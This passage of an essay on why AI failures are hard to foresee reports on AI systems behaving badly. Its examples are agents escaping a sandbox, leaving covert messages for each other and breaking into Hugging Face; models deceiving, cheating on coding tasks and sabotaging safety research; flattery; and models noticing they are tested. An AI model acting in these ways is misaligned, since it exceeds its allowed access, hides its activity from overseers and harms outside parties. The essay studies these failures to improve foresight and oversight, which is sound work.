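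These increases may be partly due to mistakes by the automated judge that marked the answers. Because every request gets 10,000 attempts, even very rare mistakes matter. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would receive at least one false flag. Its error rate must have been lower than that on the model that reached only 17.9%.

### Kinds of failure that nobody has seen

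The rule of three concerns how often failures happen. Designers may also want to know whether they have seen every kind of failure that matters. They can partly answer this with a method named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing.

Suppose a group of hospitals has recorded 200 failures and sorted them into kinds, and 30 of the failures are each the only one of their kind. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is

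$$\frac{30}{200}=15\%.$$

If we pick one of the 200 failures at random and treat it as the last to happen, there is a 30 in 200 chance that none of the other 199 resembles it.

The estimate does not measure how many unseen kinds of failure exist or how serious they are. The next new kind could be anything from a misspelt name to a death. The estimate also depends on the 200 failures being a fair sample, but hospitals probably record dramatic failures more reliably than dull ones.

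The estimate also depends on how finely the hospitals sort the failures. If they sort them by exact pathway, all 200 will probably be unique and the estimate will be 100%. If they use only a few broad categories, such as "delayed treatment", it may be close to zero.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to appear in tests

A pass on a test doesn't show how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this missing information to predict failures that haven't happened yet. For each test request, they estimate an elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour. They then measure how the highest of these probabilities grows as they include more requests.

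Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one request in $n$ reaches or exceeds. The method assumes that for large $n$, $-\log Q(n)$ shrinks by a constant factor each time $n$ grows tenfold. Suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. In base 10, $-\log Q$ has fallen from 3 to 2, so the constant factor is two-thirds. The next two values are about 1.33 and 0.89, which means one request in 10,000 is forecast to reach about 4.6%, and one in 100,000 about 13%. In practice, Jones and colleagues convert each of the ten highest probabilities $p$ to $-\log(-\log p)$, fit a straight line to the results, and extend the line.

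They tested this on Anthropic's Claude models with requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes they tried, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. That is a large error, but a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250. Its forecasts were also too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high because they make a system look safer than it is.

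Most of these results concern the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate, but a model can reveal the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues instead sampled whole answers and checked them for a revealing keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest probability of such an answer would exceed 50%.

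Angell and colleagues reduced the number of answers needed to estimate each request's elicitation probability. They draw answers from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, then weight each answer to correct for how much more likely the copy was to produce it. This matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For example, they could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. With 500 ordinary answers and no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.6%, which is 60 times higher. But the method requires access to the model's weights, so most outside overseers can't use it on a commercial model.

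They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could greatly alter the risk. For one request to one model, a simple rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A designer who had tested only the original wording would have greatly underestimated the risk from the reworded request.

Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the reworded requests to accurately forecast the highest risks among the other 70%. But they had written 25 versions of each request and split the versions at random, so almost every request probably had versions in both groups. Their result shows that the method can handle new wording, but it is much weaker evidence that the method can handle new kinds of request.

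### When real use differs from the tests

The rule of three, the Good–Turing estimate and these forecasts all assume that tests and real uses are random draws from the same pool. Jones and colleagues forecast risks for at most 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested, and did not study changes in the kind of request.

Schwarzer and Niekum found that the forecasts can go wrong even without such a change. Using real messages from chatbot users that a filter had marked as toxic, they measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven models they tested. One reason such forecasts can fail is that a rare kind of input may be missing from a small test set but present in a larger one. In one experiment, especially dangerous prompts made up 0.32% of the total, so a set of 44 test prompts usually contained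 none, while a set of 891 usually contained at least one.

Schwarzer and Niekum changed the models rather than the forecasting formula, because a better formula can't help if a model's behaviour on common inputs reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones. They repeatedly divided prompts into a small test set and a large set representing real use, and trained the model to make the forecast more accurate. In an experiment where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. A gentler version of the training reduced it by a factor of about 3 on real toxic messages.

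A model can also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. When Schwarzer and Niekum left out a safeguard against this, the forecasts improved, but the highest chance of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The training also needs examples of the rare inputs, so it can't help with a kind of input that nobody has thought to include.

New capabilities and new settings both create such inputs. If designers let the theatre agent send messages as well as reorder lists, 100,000 old tests provide almost no evidence about what it will write. An agent that has worked flawlessly in an adult hospital may encounter notes in a children's hospital that look like nothing in its tests, just as Boeing's dry laboratory did not reproduce Hawaiian air.

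A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Even without a plan to deceive anyone, a model might treat an obviously invented patient more cautiously than a real one, or less cautiously because nothing seems to be at stake.

Suppose a model recognises a share $r$ of its tests and never fails in those. Only the remaining $(1-r)n$ tests provide evidence about real use, so the rule of three becomes

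$$p\approx\frac{3}{(1-r)\,n}.$$

If the model recognises 99% of 100,000 tests, the bound rises from 3 in 100,000 to 3 in 1,000. If it recognises all of them, the tests give no bound, however many the designers run. Designers rarely know $r$, and the formula also assumes that the unrecognised tests resemble real use.

Jones and colleagues suggest that developers keep measuring elicitation probabilities after release, using the requests people actually send. This would reduce the mismatch between tests and real use, and could warn developers that a model was getting closer to a failure. But the model is already in use by then, and the first request of a new kind may cause harm.

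## Unexpected behaviour produced by training

Tests can only find habits that a model already has. Designers would be much better placed if they could predict from the training data and the reward which habits a model will acquire, but three discoveries since the start of 2025 show that they often can't. Researchers have partly explained all three, so we can check whether the explanations have helped anyone predict the next surprise.

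### Sudden jumps in ability

An older dispute was about models' abilities rather than their habits. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", such as multi-digit arithmetic, which small language models lacked and larger ones seemed to gain abruptly. If useful abilities could appear without warning, dangerous ones might also appear that way.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that some of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model gets a point only if all five digits of its answer are right. If its accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting the point rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. Someone who plotted the accuracy per digit would have seen the improvement coming. This is a good reason to check how much of any surprise comes from the measurement, though it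 doesn't show that training never causes abrupt changes.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, usually on a small set of examples. In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and their co-authors reported the results of fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. They used 6,000 examples in which a user, apparently a novice, asks for code and the assistant's answer contains a security hole that it doesn't mention. Evans, the senior author, described the work in an interview with Filan (2025).

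The model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, although the obvious expectation was that it would write bad code and otherwise behave as before. When a user said they were bored, it might suggest taking a lot of sleeping pills. Asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it might list leading Nazis. The team called this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means roughly that a model acts against what people want from it.

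The researchers found this behaviour by accident while studying whether models can describe their own habits. The fine-tuned model correctly reported that it sometimes wrote insecure code, and also gave itself a low score for alignment. Betley wondered whether the score was accurate and asked the model some unrelated questions. Some of the answers were nasty, and Evans at first suspected that the fine-tuning had broken the model and it was answering at random.

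The team therefore trained several other models for comparison. When they kept the users' requests but replaced the insecure code with secure code, only about 1 or 2% of answers were misaligned. When the users in the training data asked for insecure code, for example to study in a computer security class, most of the misalignment disappeared, according to 80,000 Hours' later interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. A model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests also rarely gave malicious answers to neutral questions. The misalignment therefore seemed to come from training the assistant to give bad code to someone who hadn't asked for it and might use it, rather than from training on code in general or from a loss of safeguards.

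The insecure-code model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 6% of the time on a set that the team had fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o gave almost none in thousands of attempts. The lower figure is the fairer estimate, because the selected questions were ones that brought out the effect. A reader commenting on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a post about a follow-up study, complained that all the most striking results depended on choices of this kind.

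A rate of 6% is also low enough that it could have other explanations. *Position* (2026), a paper on the need for stronger evidence in this field, describes models fine-tuned on odd but harmless preferences, some aesthetic and some scatological. 5.9% and 4.5% of their coherent answers counted as misaligned, compared with 4.0% in another group's experiment with insecure code. Almost any strange training data may produce a few bad answers, but this can't easily explain the higher rates in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026). Models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice in that study gave misaligned answers to 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of prompts on other subjects. The studies used different questions and scoring rules, so these figures are only roughly comparable.

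### Whether anyone could have predicted it

Before publishing, the team gave researchers a long list that mixed the real results with plausible alternatives, and asked how surprising each would be. Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025) quotes Evans as saying the researchers found the real results "highly surprising", especially the references to Hitler and the hostility to humans.

Asking researchers beforehand guarded against hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more predictable once it is known. After the paper came out, a number of people on Twitter said they had expected the result all along, but *On Emergent Misalignment*, a commentary on the paper, argues that most of them were misremembering. Evans called the exercise "a little survey", so it is decent evidence that most researchers were surprised but does little to show that nobody could have guessed the result.

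Emergent misalignment was therefore unexpected but not unforeseeable. Evans told Filan that it probably wasn't hard to discover and that even the original GPT-4 might have shown it. Anyone with access to fine-tuning could have trained a model on bad code and asked it a few dozen ordinary questions, but they had no particular reason to ask a coding model about unrelated topics such as dinner parties. Filan said he wouldn't have thought to do so either.

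Designers who know about the effect can still miss it. Some have tried to prevent it by mixing the bad examples with many good ones, or by fine-tuning on good data afterwards. This makes a model look almost normal on basic questions, but 80,000 Hours reports that it may still misbehave when a question resembles the original bad data. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on recipes that were harmless unless they contained fish or seafood, in which case they included something poisonous. When a user asked how to make money quickly, the model suggested freelancing, but when the user asked about the maritime industry, it suggested something like stealing cargo from ships. A designer could run many thousands of tests and miss this behaviour if none of them mentioned the sea.

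### Explanations of emergent misalignment

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o, which they could access fully because they work at OpenAI. They first showed that training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects had the same effect as training on insecure code. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice.

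They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into separate patterns called features, and found 2.1 million of them. The researchers picked the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most after fine-tuning, then strengthened each one in the original model to see which caused misalignment. The feature with the strongest effect responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made an ordinary GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

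This suggests a mechanism. During pre-training, a model learns to imitate many kinds of people, including nasty ones, because they all appear in its training text. Fine-tuning then makes one bad behaviour more likely, which it can do by strengthening a character who would behave that way, but the same character also does other bad things. Evans adds that someone who is kind and honest about everything except Python code is very unusual, so the model has few examples to draw on.

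The same mechanism can operate when the training data contain no bad advice to copy. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for wrong answers, it also became broadly misaligned. Its chain of thought sometimes mentioned adopting a "bad boy persona". This matches what the researchers found inside GPT-4o, though a model's account of itself can be wrong.

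The toxic persona feature could give an early warning of misalignment. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the feature was clearly more active, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. The model's score rose above zero only when the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice or 75% for code. The damage was also easy to undo, as 35 short steps of further training on secure code brought the insecure-code model's misalignment score almost to zero. However, the researchers already knew which behaviour they were trying to explain. They warn that an unknown problem would be harder to find after longer and more varied training.

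Emergent misalignment involves more than a single "evil" feature. OpenAI's follow-up paper, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found that some other features become less active in misaligned models, and that reactivating some of them improves the models' behaviour.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona explanation. They took 822 prompts from real chatbot users and used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how close each prompt was to the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, the closest prompts tended to get the most malicious answers. The average rank correlation between distance and malice was −0.73, where −1 would mean that every increase in distance went with a decrease in malice. They grouped prompts together and reported the result from each model's best layer, which probably makes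 the correlation look stronger, although they found the same trend in many layers.

They also changed the format of the training data without changing the content, for example by rewriting bad medical advice as computer code. This reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. When they asked ordinary models to play an evil character, malice did not decline with distance, unlike in the fine-tuned models. They conclude that fine-tuning does something different from making a model adopt a persona.

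That is good evidence against a complete switch to an evil character, which Evans never claimed. He told Filan that the insecure-code model was much more malicious when a question looked like its training data, and that its normal helpful persona seemed to persist elsewhere. A partial change of persona could produce the pattern Li and colleagues found.

The internal change that accompanies misalignment varies between models, which is harder to explain with the persona theory. In one model family, bad medical and financial advice caused very similar changes, but the change caused by insecure code was almost unrelated to that caused by medical advice. Removing the insecure-code pattern from a model trained on medical advice made that model worse. By contrast, Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona feature active in every misaligned version of GPT-4o they examined, including the one trained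 on code. The two groups used different models and methods, so both may be right about the models they studied. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes the reason for such broad effects as contested.

### Subliminal learning

Companies often train a smaller or newer model on the output of an existing one, which is called distillation. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Evans and their co-authors found that a bad habit can pass between models through data that seem unrelated to it, so removing every example that shows the habit may not stop it from spreading.

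Researchers told a "teacher" model to love owls and then asked it to continue thousands of number sequences. They discarded any answer that wasn't a properly formatted list of numbers, which removed 23 to 38% of the data, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it picked the owl about 60% of the time, 80,000 Hours reports. Nobody could have learned of this preference by reading the numbers, and the researchers found it only by asking the student about animals.

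They also found that the preference passed easily when teacher and student came from the same original model, but not from, say, a GPT model to one of Meta's Llama models. This suggests that the cause wasn't a hidden association between certain numbers and owls in human writing. If it were, a Llama model should have picked up the preference too, since it was trained on much of the same internet text.

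A made-up example with two networks, a teacher and a student, shows how this could happen. Each has two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, which both start at 0. A network's preference for owls is $w_1+w_2$, and the number it writes is $w_1$. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises each of its weights to 0.1, so its preference becomes 0.2 and its number becomes 0.1. The student is then trained only to write 0.1. This raises its $w_1$ to 0.1, which also raises its preference for owls to 0.1, although its training data contained nothing about owls. If the student's $w_1$ had started at 0.3 instead, the same training would have lowered it to 0.1 and reduced the student's preference for owls.

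Cloud and his co-authors proved a general version of this. Let teacher and student start with the same weights. The teacher takes one tiny training step $\delta$ that reduces some error $L$, such as its failure to prefer owls. On whatever inputs the student will be trained on, let the matrix $J$ describe how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then change by about $J\delta$. If the student takes one small step to copy them, it moves its weights in the direction $J^{\mathsf T}J\delta$. The overlap between the two steps is

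$$\delta\cdot J^{\mathsf T}J\,\delta=\lVert J\delta\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

Since this can't be negative, the student's step doesn't move it away from what the teacher learned. To a first approximation, the student's error $L$ falls, or stays the same if the teacher's outputs on those inputs didn't change. This holds for any inputs, including number sequences. The shared starting point matters because otherwise the student's errors would also include all the original differences between the two models, and correcting those could move the student's weights in any direction.

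The theorem makes the result much less mysterious, but it covers only one tiny training step and doesn't predict the size of the effect. In practice, researchers train students for many steps and often give the teacher its trait through written instructions, without changing its weights.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect depends heavily on the training method. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves computing power by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on. In the paper's experiments, traits passed to students best when this add-on was of medium size, and didn't pass at all when the researchers trained every weight. The effect also depended on the wording of the conversation. Before training, a Qwen model, made by Alibaba, mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers to questions about animals. After training,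 it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when the researchers included the same opening instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% when they left those instructions out.

These results don't contradict the theorem, since an effect can be in the predicted direction and still be too small to notice. But they make subliminal learning look less like a universal danger. Because LoRA is common, the effect could still matter to designers even if it is an artefact of LoRA. Nief and colleagues couldn't check the original experiments on OpenAI's models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

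Researchers still disagree about how the trait is transmitted. One suggestion is that making one word or number more probable unavoidably makes unrelated ones more probable too. Another is that the trait is transmitted through the few places where teacher and student would have chosen different digits, and skipping those places in training removes the effect. The teacher and student usually have to descend from the same model, but *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can pass between unrelated models when the teacher answers a wide enough range of questions.

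### The goblins

The third case involved products that millions of people were using. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors.

OpenAI first noticed ChatGPT's growing use of the word "goblin" in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so staff checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked them to include the word. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen by 52%. This did not seem very alarming, and no test score had got worse.

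Mentions of goblins became more common with GPT-5.4, and this time the investigators found a pattern. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the one called "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins nearly 80 times as often as other responses did, partly because the personality was instructed to use playful language.

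The investigators then compared how the reward signals had scored answers to the same tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to the answers with creature words, which nobody had intended.

OpenAI had applied that reward only when the model was using the Nerdy personality, but goblins were also spreading to other conversations. As mentions increased in Nerdy answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in the rest. OpenAI's explanation is a feedback loop:

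1. The reward favours playful answers, some of which mention goblins.
2. The model therefore mentions goblins more often.
3. OpenAI uses some of the model's answers as examples for further training.
4. The model learns from these examples to mention goblins in other settings too.

The evidence for the first part is strong. The evidence for the spread is more circumstantial, mainly that two rates rose together and that goblins appeared in later training data. Training the same model again without the Nerdy reward would be a better test, but expensive.

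OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Employees noticed its frequent references to goblins as soon as they tried it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and had to add an instruction to suppress them.

A few mentions of goblins did no harm, unlike the flattery that GPT-4o had learned a year earlier, but a worse habit could spread in the same way. Suppose the theatre agent offered a "brisk" style for its messages, and the reward for this style happened to favour messages that left out doubts about a patient's fitness for surgery. If designers reused those messages as training examples, the agent might start to leave out doubts in its normal style too. This habit would also be harder to detect, because OpenAI could search for the word "goblin", but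 a text search can't find doubts that the agent never wrote down.

### What the explanations have predicted

Researchers have used emergent misalignment to predict some related effects. Evans's group reasoned that if fine-tuning changes a model's persona, even harmless data might produce a harmful persona. Evans told 80,000 Hours that they fine-tuned a model on 90 innocuous facts that matched Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner, and left out his name and politics. The model then gave its name as Adolf Hitler and expressed his political views. This matched the group's prediction, though Evans admits that they had to experiment with the set-up to make it work.

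Researchers at Anthropic tested whether the effect would also occur in training more like their own. They trained a Claude model on coding tasks, some of which it could pass by cheating. It learned to cheat, and then became deceptive and tried to sabotage safety research. A similar experiment by Wang and colleagues had less clear results. Their cheating model scored 0% on their main misalignment test, but it became more deceptive and its toxic persona feature was more active.

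Yet later results surprised even the people who knew these ideas best. Evans's group was investigating something else when it fine-tuned a model on about 200 old-fashioned names for birds. The model began to behave as if it were living in the 19th century. When asked for a recent invention, it might mention the electric telegraph, and some of its views about women were equally dated. The persona theory explains this well, but nobody had used it to predict the result. The theory also doesn't explain why the same data affect some models and not others.

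The goblin investigation gave OpenAI a more limited kind of foresight. Once OpenAI knew what to look for, it searched GPT-5.5's training data and found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate. If OpenAI had found the cause a few months earlier, it could have predicted GPT-5.5's goblin tic and probably prevented it.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested prediction more systematically. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of bad behaviour, such as flattery and deception. Forecasters had to predict whether training a given model on a given dataset would make one of these behaviours noticeably worse. The researchers reserved the five most capable models and some of the datasets for the final test, so that forecasters couldn't rely on having seen similar cases.

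The researchers scored each forecaster by how often it gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the behaviour got worse than to one where it didn't. Guessing would score 0.5 on average. Leading AI models, given a description of the case and 100 training examples, scored between 0.48 and 0.65. A purpose-built system scored 0.80. It used an AI model to read the dataset and rate how strongly it encouraged each kind of bad behaviour, then combined the ratings with statistics from earlier experiments. The most useful measure by far was the dataset's highest rating for any of the 16 behaviours, whether or not that behaviour was the one being predicted. The researchers included this measure because of the earlier finding that bad training data can strengthen a generally bad persona, so knowledge of a mechanism helped with prediction in this case.

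The system's probabilities were also reasonably accurate, with an average squared error of 0.134. Behaviour got worse in about 22% of the test cases, so assigning every case a probability of 22% would have given an error of $0.22\times0.78\approx0.17$. The system did better than this baseline, but not by a large margin. When it had to say yes or no to whether behaviour would get worse, on an even mixture of cases where it did and didn't, the system was right 69.7% of the time.

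Chen and colleagues measured bad behaviour with multiple-choice questions, and it is unclear how well these represent open conversation. They also used the system to remove suspicious examples from ordinary training data. This often improved the models' multiple-choice answers, but when an automated auditor held longer conversations with one of the models, the benefit was too small to be certain. Each forecast also concerned a type of behaviour that somebody had already listed, and nobody would have listed a fondness for goblins. That fondness came from reinforcement learning, on which the system hasn't been tried.

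## How warning signs and obvious conclusions are missed

People can fail to foresee a harm even when they have the evidence they need. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had noticed agents misbehaving several times in the previous weeks. After the break-in, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own agents were responsible.

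### The signals before the Hugging Face intrusion

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it ran such tests in a sandbox, an environment designed to isolate agents from the internet. The agents could still get software packages from a shared internal service.

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note in this service asking other agents to upload it. The next day, other agents began finding such notes and went on to write their own. The service had become a message board, although OpenAI never meant agents in separate runs to communicate. The table shows what happened next.

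| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people at OpenAI knew and did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents used the shared service to reach the internet | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and some of the forbidden internet access. OpenAI's report mentions no action in response. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network | Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym test and found the message board. On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. |
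| 4–7 July | Heavy use by agents knocked out the shared service | Responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt it with tighter access and reported the flaw to its developer. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. |
| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet again, and broke into Hugging Face from 11 July | Nobody knew about the break-in. |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the incident affected OpenAI's data. |
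| 19 July | The monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual account activity | Responders linked the activity to ExploitGym but not to Hugging Face. |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored | OpenAI asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own break-in, so OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible. |

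OpenAI admits that "with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals … could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes the company as both missing the signs and failing to act on them. These are different failures. Nobody saw the break-in while it was happening, but the staff who handled the June alert had found the message board and still let the test continue.

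### Information in different hands

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* states that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were getting onto the internet, though only one team knew. The June responders also knew about the message board, but in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know it existed or understand why communication between agents mattered.

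People outside the company also had some of the evidence. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents spent about two months using a nearly dormant programming wiki as another message board. Independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits, and about half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. The wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June. OpenAI has confirmed the incident but did not say in its statement when it found out.

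Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server while investigating its own break-in, and OpenAI learned of this on 20 July. The two companies could perhaps have solved the case on 17 July if Hugging Face had already found the name by then, but OpenAI was asking about the safety of its own data that day.

A single warning sign is often weak evidence. Suppose designers run agents 100,000 times and 10 of the runs are dangerous. A monitor flags 99% of the dangerous runs and 1% of the rest. It will correctly flag about 9.9 dangerous runs and wrongly flag about 999.9 harmless ones, so the share of alerts that are real is

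$$\frac{9.9}{9.9+999.9}\approx 1\%.$$

If each alert takes 15 minutes to check, staff will spend about 250 hours finding those ten runs. Someone who dismissed every alert without reading it would be right 99% of the time but miss every dangerous run.

Several signs together can be much stronger evidence than one. In this example, an alert is 99 times as likely from a dangerous run as from a harmless one, so each independent alert about a run multiplies the odds of danger by 99. The odds start at 1 to 9,999 and rise to about 1 to 101 after one alert, roughly even after two, and about 97 to 1 after three. If three people each see a different one of these alerts, each should think the run is probably harmless, but someone who sees all three should be 99% sure it is dangerous.

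OpenAI's signals came from several runs and weren't independent, so combining them would have had less effect than if they had been. But by 5 July the company had a team's observation from May, an alert from June and a disabled service, and anyone who considered all three together would have had good reason to worry.

The low share of real alerts doesn't explain the decision of 27 June, because by then the responders had investigated the alert, found a real cause and were deciding whether it mattered. Perhaps scanning a network looked like normal work for an agent in a hacking test. This is only a guess, because OpenAI's report includes almost none of its employees' reasoning, as Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*.

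### A fixed idea of the problem

Once people decide what kind of problem they face, they tend to look for evidence of that kind of problem. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI admits that it first understood the incident "primarily as a security issue". It later concluded that the cause was models resorting to forbidden strategies to solve hard tasks.

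The repairs of 5 and 6 July fit the first view. Responders removed a shared password and blocked the routes the agents had used, which is a sensible way to fix a software flaw. But the agents were also looking for flaws. Some had been trained while the message board existed, and on 8 July they found a new way to leave each other messages in the rebuilt service. On 17 July, OpenAI was again thinking about security, this time as a possible victim.

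Psychologists have studied a simpler version of this effect, called inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something in plain view because they are concentrating on something else. *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), by Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe, describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched lung scans for nodules, small growths that can be signs of cancer. The last scan included a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists didn't report seeing it, though eye-tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

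*The invisible breast cancer* (2021), by Lauren Williams, Drew and colleagues, found a similar effect with a real medical problem, which radiologists have more reason to notice than a gorilla. Of 50 radiologists asked to look for lung nodules, 66% missed a breast tumour about 9 centimetres across. Of another 30 asked to look for a wider range of abnormalities, only 3% missed it. So the radiologists had the skill to find the tumour, but most missed it when their instructions directed them to look for something else.

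OpenAI had given its overseers a similarly narrow task. It used automated monitors to check models' chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour, but had concentrated them on its employees' use of coding agents rather than on research tests. OpenAI claims that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, though by then the company knew what to look for.

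Missing a risk in this way is sometimes called a failure of imagination, a phrase the 9/11 Commission made famous. The phrase partly fits OpenAI's sandbox. According to OpenAI, the sandbox controls addressed risks such as unauthorised internet traffic. The company doesn't list messages between separate runs among those risks, and it had given many runs the same password to the shared service. Somebody would have needed imagination before May to foresee agents using that service to cooperate, but once an internal team had watched an agent do so, the team only needed to remember it and tell the right people.

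### The update that users liked

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI had a warning that its measurements did not support. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably made the problem worse.

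Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. So did an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of users who had the old one. Experienced staff also talked to the model. Some thought it felt slightly off, and others were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody had explicitly asked these testers to look for sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing that risk for some time.

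OpenAI released the model with good measurements, despite its testers' unease. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version. It calls the release "the wrong call" and writes that it should have paid closer attention to its testers.

The A/B test was less reassuring than it seemed, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to win users' approval and then tested it by measuring users' approval. A flattering model does well on both, so a good result couldn't show whether the update was helpful or sycophantic. The automated tests couldn't show this either, because none that OpenAI ran before release specifically measured sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work wasn't yet part of the release process.

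Some invented numbers show how informative the testers' unease might have been. Suppose 10 updates in every 100 have a serious problem of this kind, and the A/B test looks just as good for those as for the rest. A good result then leaves the chance of a problem at 10%. Now suppose testers feel uneasy about 6 of the 10 bad updates and 18 of the 90 good ones. If they are uneasy, the chance of a problem rises to 6 in 24, or 25%. That would probably justify spending a few days finding out what felt wrong, though it doesn't justify abandoning the update.

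The real figure depends on how often testers had been uneasy about earlier updates that turned out fine, which OpenAI doesn't mention. If they complained about nearly every update, OpenAI had good reason to discount their feelings.

### Growing used to anomalies

A warning sign can seem less alarming when people see it repeatedly. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called one form of this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

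Rubber rings sealed the joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas was not supposed to damage them, but engineers found damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, and after several later ones. Each time, they analysed the damage, decided that the remaining safety margin was enough and approved further flights. In Vaughan's account, each decision seemed reasonable given the last one, rather than being a reckless breach of the rules, and damage that had once been a surprise became an accepted part of flying.

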